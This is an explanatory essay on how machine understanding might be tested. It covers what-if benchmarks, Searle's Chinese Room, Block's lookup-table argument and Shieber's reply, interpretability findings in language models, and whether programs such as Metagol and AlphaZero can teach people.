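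Their test has three levels. What-questions require facts, such as the charge of the electron. Why-questions require explanations, and the harder ones include a contrast, such as why one patient rather than another got better with a treatment. What-if questions are about how things would change if something were different, such as what would happen to a weight bobbing on a spring if the spring were stiffer or broke.

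The spring shows why these questions are harder to answer by rote. The time for one bob is T = 2π√(m/k), where m is the mass of the weight and k is the stiffness of the spring. Anyone who has memorised the formula can work out that a spring four times as stiff halves the time. On the Moon the time would stay the same, because gravity isn't in the formula, although a pendulum there would take about 2.4 times as long to swing. If the spring breaks, the formula no longer applies. To answer correctly about the Moon or the broken spring, a student has to know what the formula depends on and when it holds.

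Barman and colleagues would score a person or machine by the number of correct answers, with some questions counting for more than others. Experts in each field would write the questions, and the pass mark would depend on the purpose of the test. They keep the easier levels because a system that can explain the spring but can't say what would happen on the Moon still understands something. A high score would show a high degree of understanding of springs, but would not measure general intelligence. Barman and colleagues hold that understanding is the ability to answer such questions, so a high score would be more than evidence of it. For Bieger and Thórisson, understanding is an accurate inner model, and tests can only provide evidence of it.

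A machine might pass such a test by memorising the answers. Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, describes two lawyers who passed the bar exam with identical answers, one by studying law and the other by memorising the answers without knowing any law. To guard against this, Barman and colleagues would keep the answers off the internet and ask for unusual contrasts. Their paper plans a benchmark but does not provide a finished one. According to Middlebrooks, in *Does AI understand what it produces?*, de Regt was still exploring a common measure for people and machines in November 2025.

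Another difficulty is the number of questions a test needs. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) also defines understanding by how well someone answers questions about a subject. It requires a good average score, for example 0.7 out of 1, and almost no ridiculous answers, for example fewer than one in a thousand. To be 95% confident that the second condition holds, a tester needs roughly 3,000 random questions with no ridiculous answers. A system that gives ridiculous answers exactly one time in a thousand has a 5% chance of getting through that many without one, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

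Leyton-Brown and Shoham argue that explanations can reduce this number. A pupil who explains how to carry digits in addition has in effect answered many sums that nobody set. This is probably the best practical reason for asking machines to explain themselves. But it assumes that whoever gives an explanation can also apply it, and language models sometimes define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

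Leyton-Brown and Shoham also let a system answer "I don't know", which can score highly on a question that nobody has settled yet. In *Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, Zappa (2026) argues that a machine that understands a statement should be able to check it, connect it to what the machine already knows, derive consequences from it and act on it. As a separate test, the machine should also be able to report the limits of its knowledge and refuse questions that fall outside them. This is close to the mis-posed question test, though a question can be well posed and still be beyond a system's knowledge. Kant had already counted knowing what one may reasonably ask as a sign of insight.

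### WhatIfBench

In August 2026, *The Illusion of What If* introduced WhatIfBench, a benchmark made up entirely of what-if questions. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that attacked KataGo, collected 611 candidate questions from sources such as the webcomic xkcd's What If series and an alternative history forum. They kept 220, of which 113 are about science and technology, 79 about history and society, and 28 about both. One asks what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. No one knows the correct answer to such a question, so the benchmark scores the reasoning.

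A language model, GPT-5.4, gives each answer two scores. For the process score, it breaks the answer into separate claims and draws an arrow wherever one claim is supposed to lead to another. For example, if an answer says that without smartphones fewer people would have used the internet on the move, and that taxi apps would therefore have failed, an arrow goes from the first claim to the second. GPT-5.4 then judges, yes or no, whether the text supports each arrow, and the process score is the share of arrows judged to be supported. For the rubric score, it marks the answer from 1 to 10 on requirements written for that question, such as keeping to the premise, covering the main mechanisms and stating uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two, out of 100.

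| Model | Process | Rubric | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

All six models did better on science and technology than on history and society. Wang, Du and colleagues also examined the faults in answers with a final score below 60. For every model the most common was a causal gap, where the answer gives a consequence without the steps that lead to it. Gaps appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek's. Models also drifted from the premise in 15% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30% to 39% of the other models'. An answer about a world without smartphones would do this if it mentioned what people there post from their phones.

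GPT-5.4's marks agree fairly well with people's. Its final scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human scores, compared with 0.94 between human markers. But GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as the winner, which could bias its marks. The paper discusses this in an appendix.

A score of 64.6 is harder to interpret. The main results include no scores for people, and a well-read person answering off the top of their head might do worse. The process score also checks only whether the answer states a causal link, not whether the link is real. A model could write that the tides would rise if the Moon vanished because the Earth's gravity would be stronger, and that link could pass. The rubric might catch the mistake, but the process score is half the total. A model can also lose marks for leaving out an intermediate step that it recognizes but treats as too obvious to state. So the results are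 good evidence that the models' written accounts have gaps, but weaker evidence about what the models understand.

### Knowing more than one can tell

An old objection to this approach is that people lose marks for what they leave unsaid. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, argued that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called what we can't tell tacit knowledge. For example, people can recognise a friend's face among thousands but can't say how they do it.

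His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to tip to one side steers towards that side, and the curve pushes the bicycle upright again. Polanyi worked out that for a given lean, the sharpness of the curve has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed, a curve a quarter as sharp is enough. Cyclists follow this rule, but hardly any of them could state it, and learning the formula would not stop a beginner from falling off. If someone can follow a rule without being able to put it into words, then failing to give an account doesn't show that they lack the knowledge.

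Polanyi's cases are mostly about skill and recognition. The philosopher of science Peter Lipton went further in *Understanding without Explanation* (2009), arguing that people can understand why something happens without having an explanation of it. He took understanding to be what explanations normally provide, such as knowledge of causes or of what had to happen, and then looked for other ways to get it.

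One of his examples is the path of Mars, which usually drifts in one direction against the stars but sometimes turns back for a few weeks. Someone watching an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, can see why Mars appears to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it on the inside, though they may be unable to put the explanation into words afterwards.

Another example is Galileo's argument about falling bodies. Suppose heavy things fall faster than light ones, and a light stone is tied to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone, so it should also fall faster. Since it can't do both, all bodies must fall at the same rate, air resistance aside. According to Lipton, the argument makes people understand that this must be so without explaining why.

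### Skill and understanding

One reply to Polanyi is that skill and understanding are different achievements. The cyclist can ride without understanding why bicycles stay up. Ordinary speech supports this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of chicken-sexers, who can tell male chicks from female ones without being able to say how. People readily say that chicken-sexers know the sex of a chick, but it would be much stranger to say that someone understands the American Civil War without being able to explain anything about it. The psychologist Frank Keil has also found that people often believe they understand how the pedals drive a bicycle and then give badly mistaken explanations. Riding evidently doesn't teach people the explanation, even if it makes them feel that they have one.

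Being able to do something and understanding it can overlap. In *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, De Jong and De Haro (2025) compare a taxi driver with a mechanic. The driver understands the car well enough to drive it but may be helpless when it breaks down. They count the driver's ability as real but more limited understanding, and would test each kind of understanding with different what-if questions. A driver should know what would happen if the car braked hard on ice, and a designer should know what would happen if the brakes were made of something else. A cyclist who can ride and can also say that a slower rider has to steer more sharply understands a little about balance.

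The appeal to skill doesn't answer Lipton, because the person at the orrery has learned why Mars turns back, and that isn't a skill like riding. Lipton's Galileo example is less of a problem for the view. Galileo's argument may not explain why bodies fall as they do, but it gives reasons for believing that they fall at the same rate, so it is an account in Brandom's sense. Some philosophers, including Stephen Grimm, accept that understanding can be inarticulate.

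But the person at the orrery could still pass a test. If asked whether Jupiter ever seems to go backwards, they could turn the handle until the Earth overtakes Jupiter, and point. If they couldn't do anything like this, we would have little reason to think they had understood what they saw. They need to grasp what depends on what, and words are only one way to show that they do. Hills's requirement that people explain in their own words is then too strict, but her requirements about similar cases still hold.

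This matters for machines that don't use language. Failing KataGo because it can't describe a liberty would be as unfair as failing the person at the orrery. A tester can pose a what-if question by changing the stones on the board and watching what KataGo plays. The large ring was such a question, and KataGo could have answered it with a move.

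## The view that outward behaviour cannot settle the question

A tester who puts a what-if question to KataGo on the board can judge its understanding only by its moves. Some philosophers think no moves or words, however good, could establish that a machine understands, because a process without understanding could produce the same ones. Around 1980, the American philosophers John Searle and Ned Block each described such a process. Searle imagined a man following rules to reply in a language he can't read, and Block imagined a machine that looks up every reply in a table.

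### The Chinese Room

Searle directed his argument at programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues had written at Yale, before Schank proposed his explanation test. Such a program could take a story about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying, and answer that the man didn't eat it, though the story never says so. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called this view "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", which uses programs only as tools for studying the mind.

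To test the strong view, he imagined doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and choosing which ones to pass back. Unknown to him, the batches are background information about restaurants, a story in which someone orders a hamburger, and questions about the story. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also gets stories and questions in English and answers those equally well, but he understands only the English ones.

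The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A program works on symbols by their shapes alone. It has syntax, which is rules for arranging symbols, but no semantics, which is what the symbols mean.
2. A person could follow any such program for Chinese and still not understand a word of Chinese.
3. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle accepts that machines can think. He counts the brain as a machine and holds that its physical and chemical processes cause understanding. He accepts that an artificial device with the same causal powers could understand too, and leaves it to experiment whether some other chemistry has those powers. He denies only that the right program would be enough, whatever it ran on.

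The most common answer is the systems reply. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. On this view, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises the rules and symbols and does all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside the man, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

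A defender of the systems reply can dispute that last step. The man correctly answers a question in Chinese about whether the customer ate the hamburger, but when asked in English, he has no idea what story the question is about. The defender can say that his head now holds two systems, and that the English speaker is in no position to report on the other one. Searle answers that the Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", but that is the point in dispute. He can fairly object that the only reason anyone has given for crediting the Chinese part with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and the example was meant to show that right answers aren't enough. The example does show that whoever carries out a program need not understand what it is about, but whether anything else in the room understands depends on what one already thinks understanding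 is.

Critics also raised Turing's point that people know one another's minds only through behaviour. Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He accepted behaviour as evidence, agreeing that it would be rational to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved like a person over a wide enough range. But he thought we should stop doing so if we learned that a formal program accounted for everything the robot did.

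### Block's table

The other imaginary process is much simpler. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block attacked the idea that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say. He used "intelligence" broadly, to mean the ability to think at all, and his argument applies equally to understanding.

Block imagines a machine that would say something sensible whatever a judge typed for an hour, but which he says "has the intelligence of a toaster". A large team of programmers first lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which at least one side's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team writes them as Block's Aunt Bertha might answer. When the judge types a sentence, the machine searches the stored list for all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the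 judge responds, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

One objection is that every computer owes its intelligence to its programmers. Block replied that if programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it then showed would be its own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to its parents. But when the table produces a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation. Block compared this to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. The man's moves are brilliant, but we can't judge from them how well he plays.

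Block added in a note that the same table would be just as stupid if it had come about by cosmic accident, with no copying, because all it does is look things up. His view, which he called psychologism, was that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. The processing needn't be human. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they traded with us and wrote for our journals but turned out to have very different minds. He ruled out only processing that lacks a certain "richness", and admitted that he couldn't say much about what this was. He also disagreed with Searle, because he believed that some systems that manipulate symbols do think.

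### Why nobody could build it

Shieber (2006) points out in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956. Nobody has come close to building one, and simple arithmetic explains why.

Suppose the judge types 1,000 characters, less than a page, over a whole conversation, using a keyboard with 100 symbols. There are 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, different strings the judge could type, and the table needs a reply for each. Physicists estimate that the observable universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits of information. Even if each reply took up a single bit, the table would be too big by a factor of 10¹⁸⁸⁰.

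Most of those strings are gibberish, but a judge could type gibberish. The table would still be too large if it covered only ordinary English. Shannon estimated that each character of English carries about one bit of information, because the preceding text makes most alternatives unlikely. By that estimate, there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, English strings of this length.

Block knew this, and worked with a rough figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for an hour's conversation. He suggested ways to shrink the table, such as limiting everyone to Basic English, which has 850 words, but there are still about 10²⁹³ possible 100-word sequences from that list. He also speculated that if matter were infinitely divisible, the table might fit inside a human head. His main answer was that he didn't need to build it, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single possible counterexample refutes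 such a claim, even if the laws of physics forbid it.

### What a short conversation can rule out

Shieber (2007) accepted that answer but asked how much it matters to someone running a test. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* borrows an idea from the theory of computation, the interactive proof, in which a verifier asks unpredictable questions until the chance that the other party is bluffing becomes negligible.

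In one of his examples, someone claims that two enormous networks of dots and lines differ in structure, which the verifier can't check directly. So the verifier secretly picks one network, shuffles its dots, and asks the claimant which network it was. If the networks differ, the claimant can work it out. If they have the same structure, the shuffled copy gives no clue, and the claimant can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

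A Turing test can work in a similar way. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to at most half of all possible conversations, and a judge tries k of them at random. The chance that it responds sensibly to more than three quarters of these is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that does well on the sample therefore almost certainly has a general ability that extends to conversations the judge did not try.

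The table fails at this step. It would need little space to hold only the conversations that took place, but to have the general ability it must hold a large share of all possible conversations, and their number roughly doubles with each extra character of English. Shieber generously assumed that the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits. Since 2⁶⁷⁰ is a little more than 10²⁰⁰, even a table of that size would run out at around 670 characters, which is about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. If the universe's capacity were a thousand orders of magnitude larger, 800 words would still be enough to exhaust the table.

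The argument works only if the machine's makers could not have predicted the questions. Small talk, such as chat about the weather, is a tiny but very common part of the possible conversations, and a modest store of replies could cover much of it. Most interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment made small talk of this kind. Shieber also warns about the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics the program handles well. Someone who reads the transcript can't tell this from a real test, so strictly speaking the proof convinces only the person who chose the questions.

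### What remains of Block's point

Shieber compares two ways of thinking about intelligence. It could be like a cold, which is caused by a germ, so a boy who wants to miss school can fake the cough without having the germ. Or it could be like speaking fluent Italian, which can't be faked for an hour because anyone who can converse in perfect Italian for that long is fluent.

Block's table shows that intelligence isn't entirely like fluency, and Shieber concedes this. His revised criterion says that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This is a condition on how the system works, and Block had already said that anyone who made such a reply accepted that internal workings matter. Their views are closer than they first appear. Block was right at least about what understanding isn't,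 and Shieber showed that behaviour can still reveal something about a system's internal workings.

The test doesn't reveal everything, and Shieber says that some other argument might still defeat it. A system could lack understanding even if it has not memorised every reply. Block described a robot that works out what you would say by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body, which might not need exponential storage. He suggested that it would only be computing what you would do, not thinking your thoughts. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that a version of this claim went too far. A more practical worry is a mixture of stored replies and simple tricks, which Block proposed as a less demanding way to do as well as most people would, given how often they get bored or ramble.

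### The three tests again

All three tests are open to Block's objection. An imagined table of Go lessons could hold a sensible reply to anything a pupil might ask or get wrong. A pupil could study with it and then solve new positions unaided. That would be real transfer, but the understanding would belong to the pupil and the programmers. Nobody thinks a good Go textbook understands the game, though it already does some of this teaching.

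A stored explanation would also pass. The table would contain an explanation of why hot water loosens the stuck jar lid, and the follow-up question about the fridge wouldn't expose it, because its makers would have stored an answer to that too.

Block's programmers would have to decide how to reply to mis-posed questions and other nonsense. Block notes that if the judge types "Let's see you talk nonsense", it is sensible to reply with nonsense. Wherever a question had no proper answer, the table would contain a reply pointing this out, and it would contain no replies objecting to sound questions.

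Shieber's reply defends the tests only if they are wide-ranging and unpredictable. The impossible Go diagram shows a white group left on the board with no liberties. Each of the 361 crossings can be empty, black or white, so there are 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², possible diagrams, too many for a table to hold a verdict on each. But a short program that checks for liberties would still spot the fault. A tester who has ruled out memorising would therefore have to try other kinds of fault and ask why the fault matters.

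Searle's objection applies however short or clever the rule book is, because the man in his Chinese room would still be following it without understanding. If Searle is right, no result on any of the tests could show that a program understands. But his argument doesn't help a tester choose between two programs, since it applies equally to both. Someone deciding which program to trust as a tutor would learn more from Block, who at least says what kind of fault to look for.

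### Looking inside

If the processing matters, the next step is to examine it, because different processes can produce the same correct answer. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) gives a passage which says that Leo Strauss was a philosopher, that "he" was born in Germany, and that *Thoughts on Machiavelli* is by Strauss. The question is where the book's author was born. A careful reader works out who "he" is and answers "Germany". A program could reach the same answer by noticing that "where" calls for a place and picking the place nearest to the word "born".

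Ray Choudhury and colleagues tried to tell such strategies apart in five small language models of that period. For example, they changed "earlier" to "later" in questions comparing two films' release dates to see whether the answer changed. They also used methods that score how much each word contributed to an answer. On comparison questions, the larger models relied more often on the right words, but they still seemed to have learned particular wordings rather than what comparing involves. The researchers caution that the scores do not always reflect how a model reached its decision.

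In *What Should Replace the Turing Test?*, Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2023) propose examining a program in three steps, as if it were a participant in a psychology experiment, to find out whether it reasons the way people do.

The program first takes a series of reasoning tests on which people depart from standard logic. For example, people infer from "It is cold or cloudy" that it is possibly cold. Logicians don't accept this inference, because the premise would also be true if it were cloudy and could not be cold. A program that differs from people on such problems fails at once.

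Next the program has to explain its reasoning. The tester might ask whether "Ann is intelligent" implies that she is intelligent or rich, or both. In logic it does, but people tend to reject the inference. If the program rejects it too, the tester asks why. A humanlike answer would be that nothing in the premise supports the possibility that Ann is rich.

Finally, the tester reads the source code. The code should contain a fast intuitive system, a slower deliberate one that can withdraw a conclusion when evidence refutes it, and a way of adjusting the meaning of words such as "or" to their context. If the code relies on deep learning, Johnson-Laird and Ragni call the result "equivocal" until another algorithm can explain how the program reasons.

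This test is stricter than conversation, but it tests for human-like reasoning. A program that accepted the inference about Ann would fail even though it was logically correct, and Block's Martians would very likely fail too. The checklist for the code also comes from one theory of human reasoning, Johnson-Laird's own, and he and Ragni admit that the field is full of controversy. Asking for an explanation may not show how a program reasons, since a language model's account of how it did a sum can differ from what researchers find inside it. And since every large language model relies on deep learning, the verdict on all of them would be "equivocal".

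### Three findings about mechanisms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply the missing explanation by working out what computations a trained network performs. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use findings from this field to argue that language models are more than a large version of Block's table. They treat understanding as seeing connections and divide it into three tiers.

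The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, which connects the different appearances of one thing. A text might name the Golden Gate Bridge or mention "the colored bridge in SF". In 2024 researchers at Anthropic looked for something inside the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to all such references. Single neurons were little use because a network seems to represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the layer's activity from a much longer list of "features" while using only a few of them at a time. One feature became active when the bridge came up, in several languages and in pictures, and was strongest only for that bridge. When the researchers forced this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was,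 it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that the feature affects what the model writes and doesn't merely accompany it.

The middle tier is state-of-the-world understanding, which connects concepts into facts and tracks changes in them. The evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which one move can flip many of the opponent's discs, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on such lists without giving it the rules or a board. It learned to name legal moves, even in games with an opening they had left out of its training.

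To find out whether the model kept track of the board, they trained separate programs called probes to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Nanda and colleagues later found that much simpler probes also worked if they were trained to label discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Both teams then changed the model's internal record of a disc, and the model began to choose moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one.

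Principled understanding, the highest level, is a grasp of the rule that connects many facts. Nanda and colleagues trained a very small network on addition that wraps round at 113, as hours wrap round at 12, so that 55 + 71 = 13. The network first memorised its examples and did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

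The researchers studied the network's weights and worked out what it had learned. It treats each number as a turn around a circle, with 113 steps to a full turn. The number 55 is a turn of about 175.2 degrees and 71 is a turn of about 226.2. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the position of 13. The network scores each possible answer by how close it is to this point. On one circle, 12 and 14 score almost as high as 13, so the network repeats the calculation on circles that turn at different speeds, and only 13 scores well on all of them. The researchers checked their account by disabling this mechanism, and then everything else, at various points in training.

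This case bears directly on Block's argument. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, so a table of them would fit on any computer, and Shieber's argument about storage doesn't apply. The network at first worked something like such a table, but later worked differently. Anyone who tested it only on the sums in its training set would have seen perfect scores before and after the change.

### Mechanisms need interpreting too

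Researchers labelled a feature inside Claude "Golden Gate Bridge" after looking at what activated it, and they could have chosen the wrong label. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge a continuing debate about whether sparse autoencoders find features that the model uses. Some features may be statistical artefacts, and others may not hold up on new data.

We may label a pattern inside a model correctly and still overstate what the model understands. A climate model produces jet streams, and an expert could detect them in its numbers, but nobody would say that it understands jet streams. The probes may have found the Othello board in the same way. Beckmann and Queloz reply that simple probes would have failed if the information had been hopelessly scattered, and that changing the model's record of the board changes its moves as a change to the board itself would. The second point is stronger because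 it shows that the model uses the record as a record of the board, rather than merely containing a detectable pattern. Probes cannot settle whether this use amounts to understanding. Beckmann and Queloz can say that it does because they began by taking understanding to be a grasp of connections.

Searle would deny that finding the right processing inside a machine shows that it understands. When critics suggested a program that copied the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, he replaced the neurons with water pipes and had the man in the room turn the valves. The system produces the right Chinese answers, but Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand them. He could likewise treat the Othello record as mechanism without understanding. Examining a machine's internal processing can therefore answer Block, who wanted richer processing than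 a lookup table has, but not Searle, who denied that any processing of symbols was enough for understanding.

In practice, a tester who found a circuit for valid reasoning in a language model would still have to check whether it produced a particular answer, because a model runs many mechanisms of very different quality side by side. Beckmann and Queloz compare the model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members mostly work alone. They cite research on syllogisms that found a circuit for judging whether a conclusion follows, but other mechanisms, which respond to whether the statements sound plausible, sometimes outweigh it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument from the premises that apples are vegetations and vegetations are institutions than one from the premises that apples are edible fruits and edible fruits are fruits.

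## Does successful teaching show that the teacher understands?

Looking inside a machine rarely settles what it understands, so a tester might examine its pupils instead. The idea that teaching reveals knowledge is ancient. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguishes experience from craft, much as Plato does. A healer with experience knows that a remedy helped Callias and Socrates when they had a certain illness, while a healer with the craft knows that it helps everyone of a certain constitution who has that illness. Aristotle admits that experienced people often get better results than people who have only the theory. But he thinks craft is closer to knowledge, and he takes it as a sign of this that people who have a craft can teach it, while people with only experience can't.

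When a human master teaches an apprentice, we can fairly safely credit the master with the lesson. But when a machine's pupils improve, some of the credit may belong to the pupils, who could have worked most of it out themselves, or to the people who turned the machine's output into a lesson. Researchers have to rule out both possibilities before they can conclude much about the machine.

### Michie's three grades

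The British AI researcher Donald Michie made teaching a standard for machines in 1988. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, describe the three grades on his scale:

- A *weak* learner makes better predictions as it gets more data.
- A *strong* learner also states what it has learned in symbols, such as rules.
- An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches what it has learned to people, who then do better than people who studied the same data on their own.

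AlphaGo is a weak learner on this scale because everything it learned is in its weights. The top grade is hard to earn because people usually improve just by studying examples, and the machine gets credit only for improvement beyond that. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) praises this grade for making explanation an empirical question. An explanation fails if it doesn't make people better at the task, even if everyone finds it persuasive.

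Michie did not propose a way to measure whether people had understood a machine's rules, as *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) points out, and thirty years passed before anyone demonstrated the top grade. Muggleton and colleagues did it with Metagol, a program that looks for short logical rules that fit all the positive examples it is given and none of the negative ones. They measured understanding much as schools measure reading comprehension, by giving people a set of rules to study and then asking what followed from them. One set reads roughly like this:

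- p(X, Y) holds if p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y) both hold for some Z.
- p1(X, Y) holds if X is the father of Y, or if X is the mother of Y.

In the rules, p1 means "parent" and p means "grandparent", though neither word appears. So if John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, p(John, Harry) holds. In a first experiment, people's success with such rules depended on the rules' complexity and on whether they contained nameless concepts like p1.

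The second experiment tested Michie's top grade. Participants could not learn a relation from examples, but they could apply it once they had Metagol's definition. Muggleton and colleagues concluded that some relations are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once stated. This is a success for the machine, though it gave no lesson in the ordinary sense. It produced the rule, and the researchers presented it to people and tested them.

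### When a correct explanation makes pupils worse

A correct rule can also be a bad lesson. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns to occupy cells on a map, and whoever gets three cells on one island, or three with the same resource, wins. Few people recognise the game, so the researchers could watch them learn it again.

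Good players of noughts and crosses win by making a fork, which threatens two lines at once. An earlier program, MIGO, had learned a rule for making forks that amounts to "make a move after which your opponent can't win at once and has no reply that stops you winning next turn". To use it, a player has to imagine every reply. The program in this study, MIPlain, used pairs, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Its rule was to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none, which a player can check by looking at the board.

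Ai and colleagues predicted that a machine's theory would help people only if it was short enough and took few enough mental steps to carry out. They called these limits a cognitive window. People who learned from a theory inside the window did significantly better than people who taught themselves, and those who learned from one outside it did significantly worse.

So a failed lesson is weak evidence that the teacher doesn't understand, because the knowledge may be sound but in a form the pupil can't use. People also contributed to the successful lesson. The researchers gave MIPlain the idea of counting pairs, and *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the explanations for the Island Game were written by hand from the machine's rules. In that paper's own experiment, language models wrote the explanations, which were not yet good enough to teach people a strategy for active learning,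 in which the learner chooses which cases to examine.

### AlphaZero's lessons for grandmasters

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, doesn't produce rules. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether it had ideas about chess that people lacked but could learn.

They first collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one of them stronger, preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces one line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Every position along these lines causes a pattern of activity in the network, which can be written as a list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, that separated the preferred line from the rejected ones. Multiplying each number in z by the matching weight in v and adding up the results gives a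 score, v·z. At each step they required that

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

Among the lists that met this condition, they chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, to leave out anything irrelevant. They called each chosen list a concept. A concept has no name, and at this stage nobody knows what it is about.

Many of these concepts were likely to be useless, for example because they applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers tested whether one machine could teach them to another. They gathered positions in which a concept was especially clear. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the test positions. They trained the pupil to imitate the finished program on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Pupils trained this way improved more than pupils trained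 on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Filtering the concepts with this test removed 97.6% of them.

The next filter tested for novelty. The researchers took 17,184 positions each from AlphaZero's games and human games, and recorded the network's activity for each position. They kept a concept only if they could always rebuild it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the concepts survived both filters.

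Four grandmasters then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and its main calculations, and finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | New puzzles after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
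| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreats the bishop to a natural square. The grandmaster moved the bishop to that square immediately. After seeing the calculations, they called AlphaZero's version clever because the advanced pawn gives White something to attack later. They solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

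The improvement is encouraging but small in absolute terms. Each player faced only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the fourth player's gain was a single puzzle. The new puzzles may also have been easier, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. The published version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025), calls the human study preliminary and describes the result as a proof of concept.

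Even a much larger gain would be little evidence that AlphaZero can teach, because the researchers built the lessons. They extracted the concepts, discarded nearly all of them, chose the puzzles and decided what to show. AlphaZero supplied moves and calculations. It could not explain to a grandmaster what the examples had in common, and the researchers say that they relied on the players' ability to "connect the dots". When another grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed a similar idea afterwards, AlphaZero could not detect this or try another explanation. The study is better evidence that AlphaZero's network contains something worth learning than that AlphaZero understands it.

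### What Go players learned

Go players have been learning from programs on a much larger scale, mostly without researchers' help. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals' decisions became significantly better after programs overtook them. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves had been.

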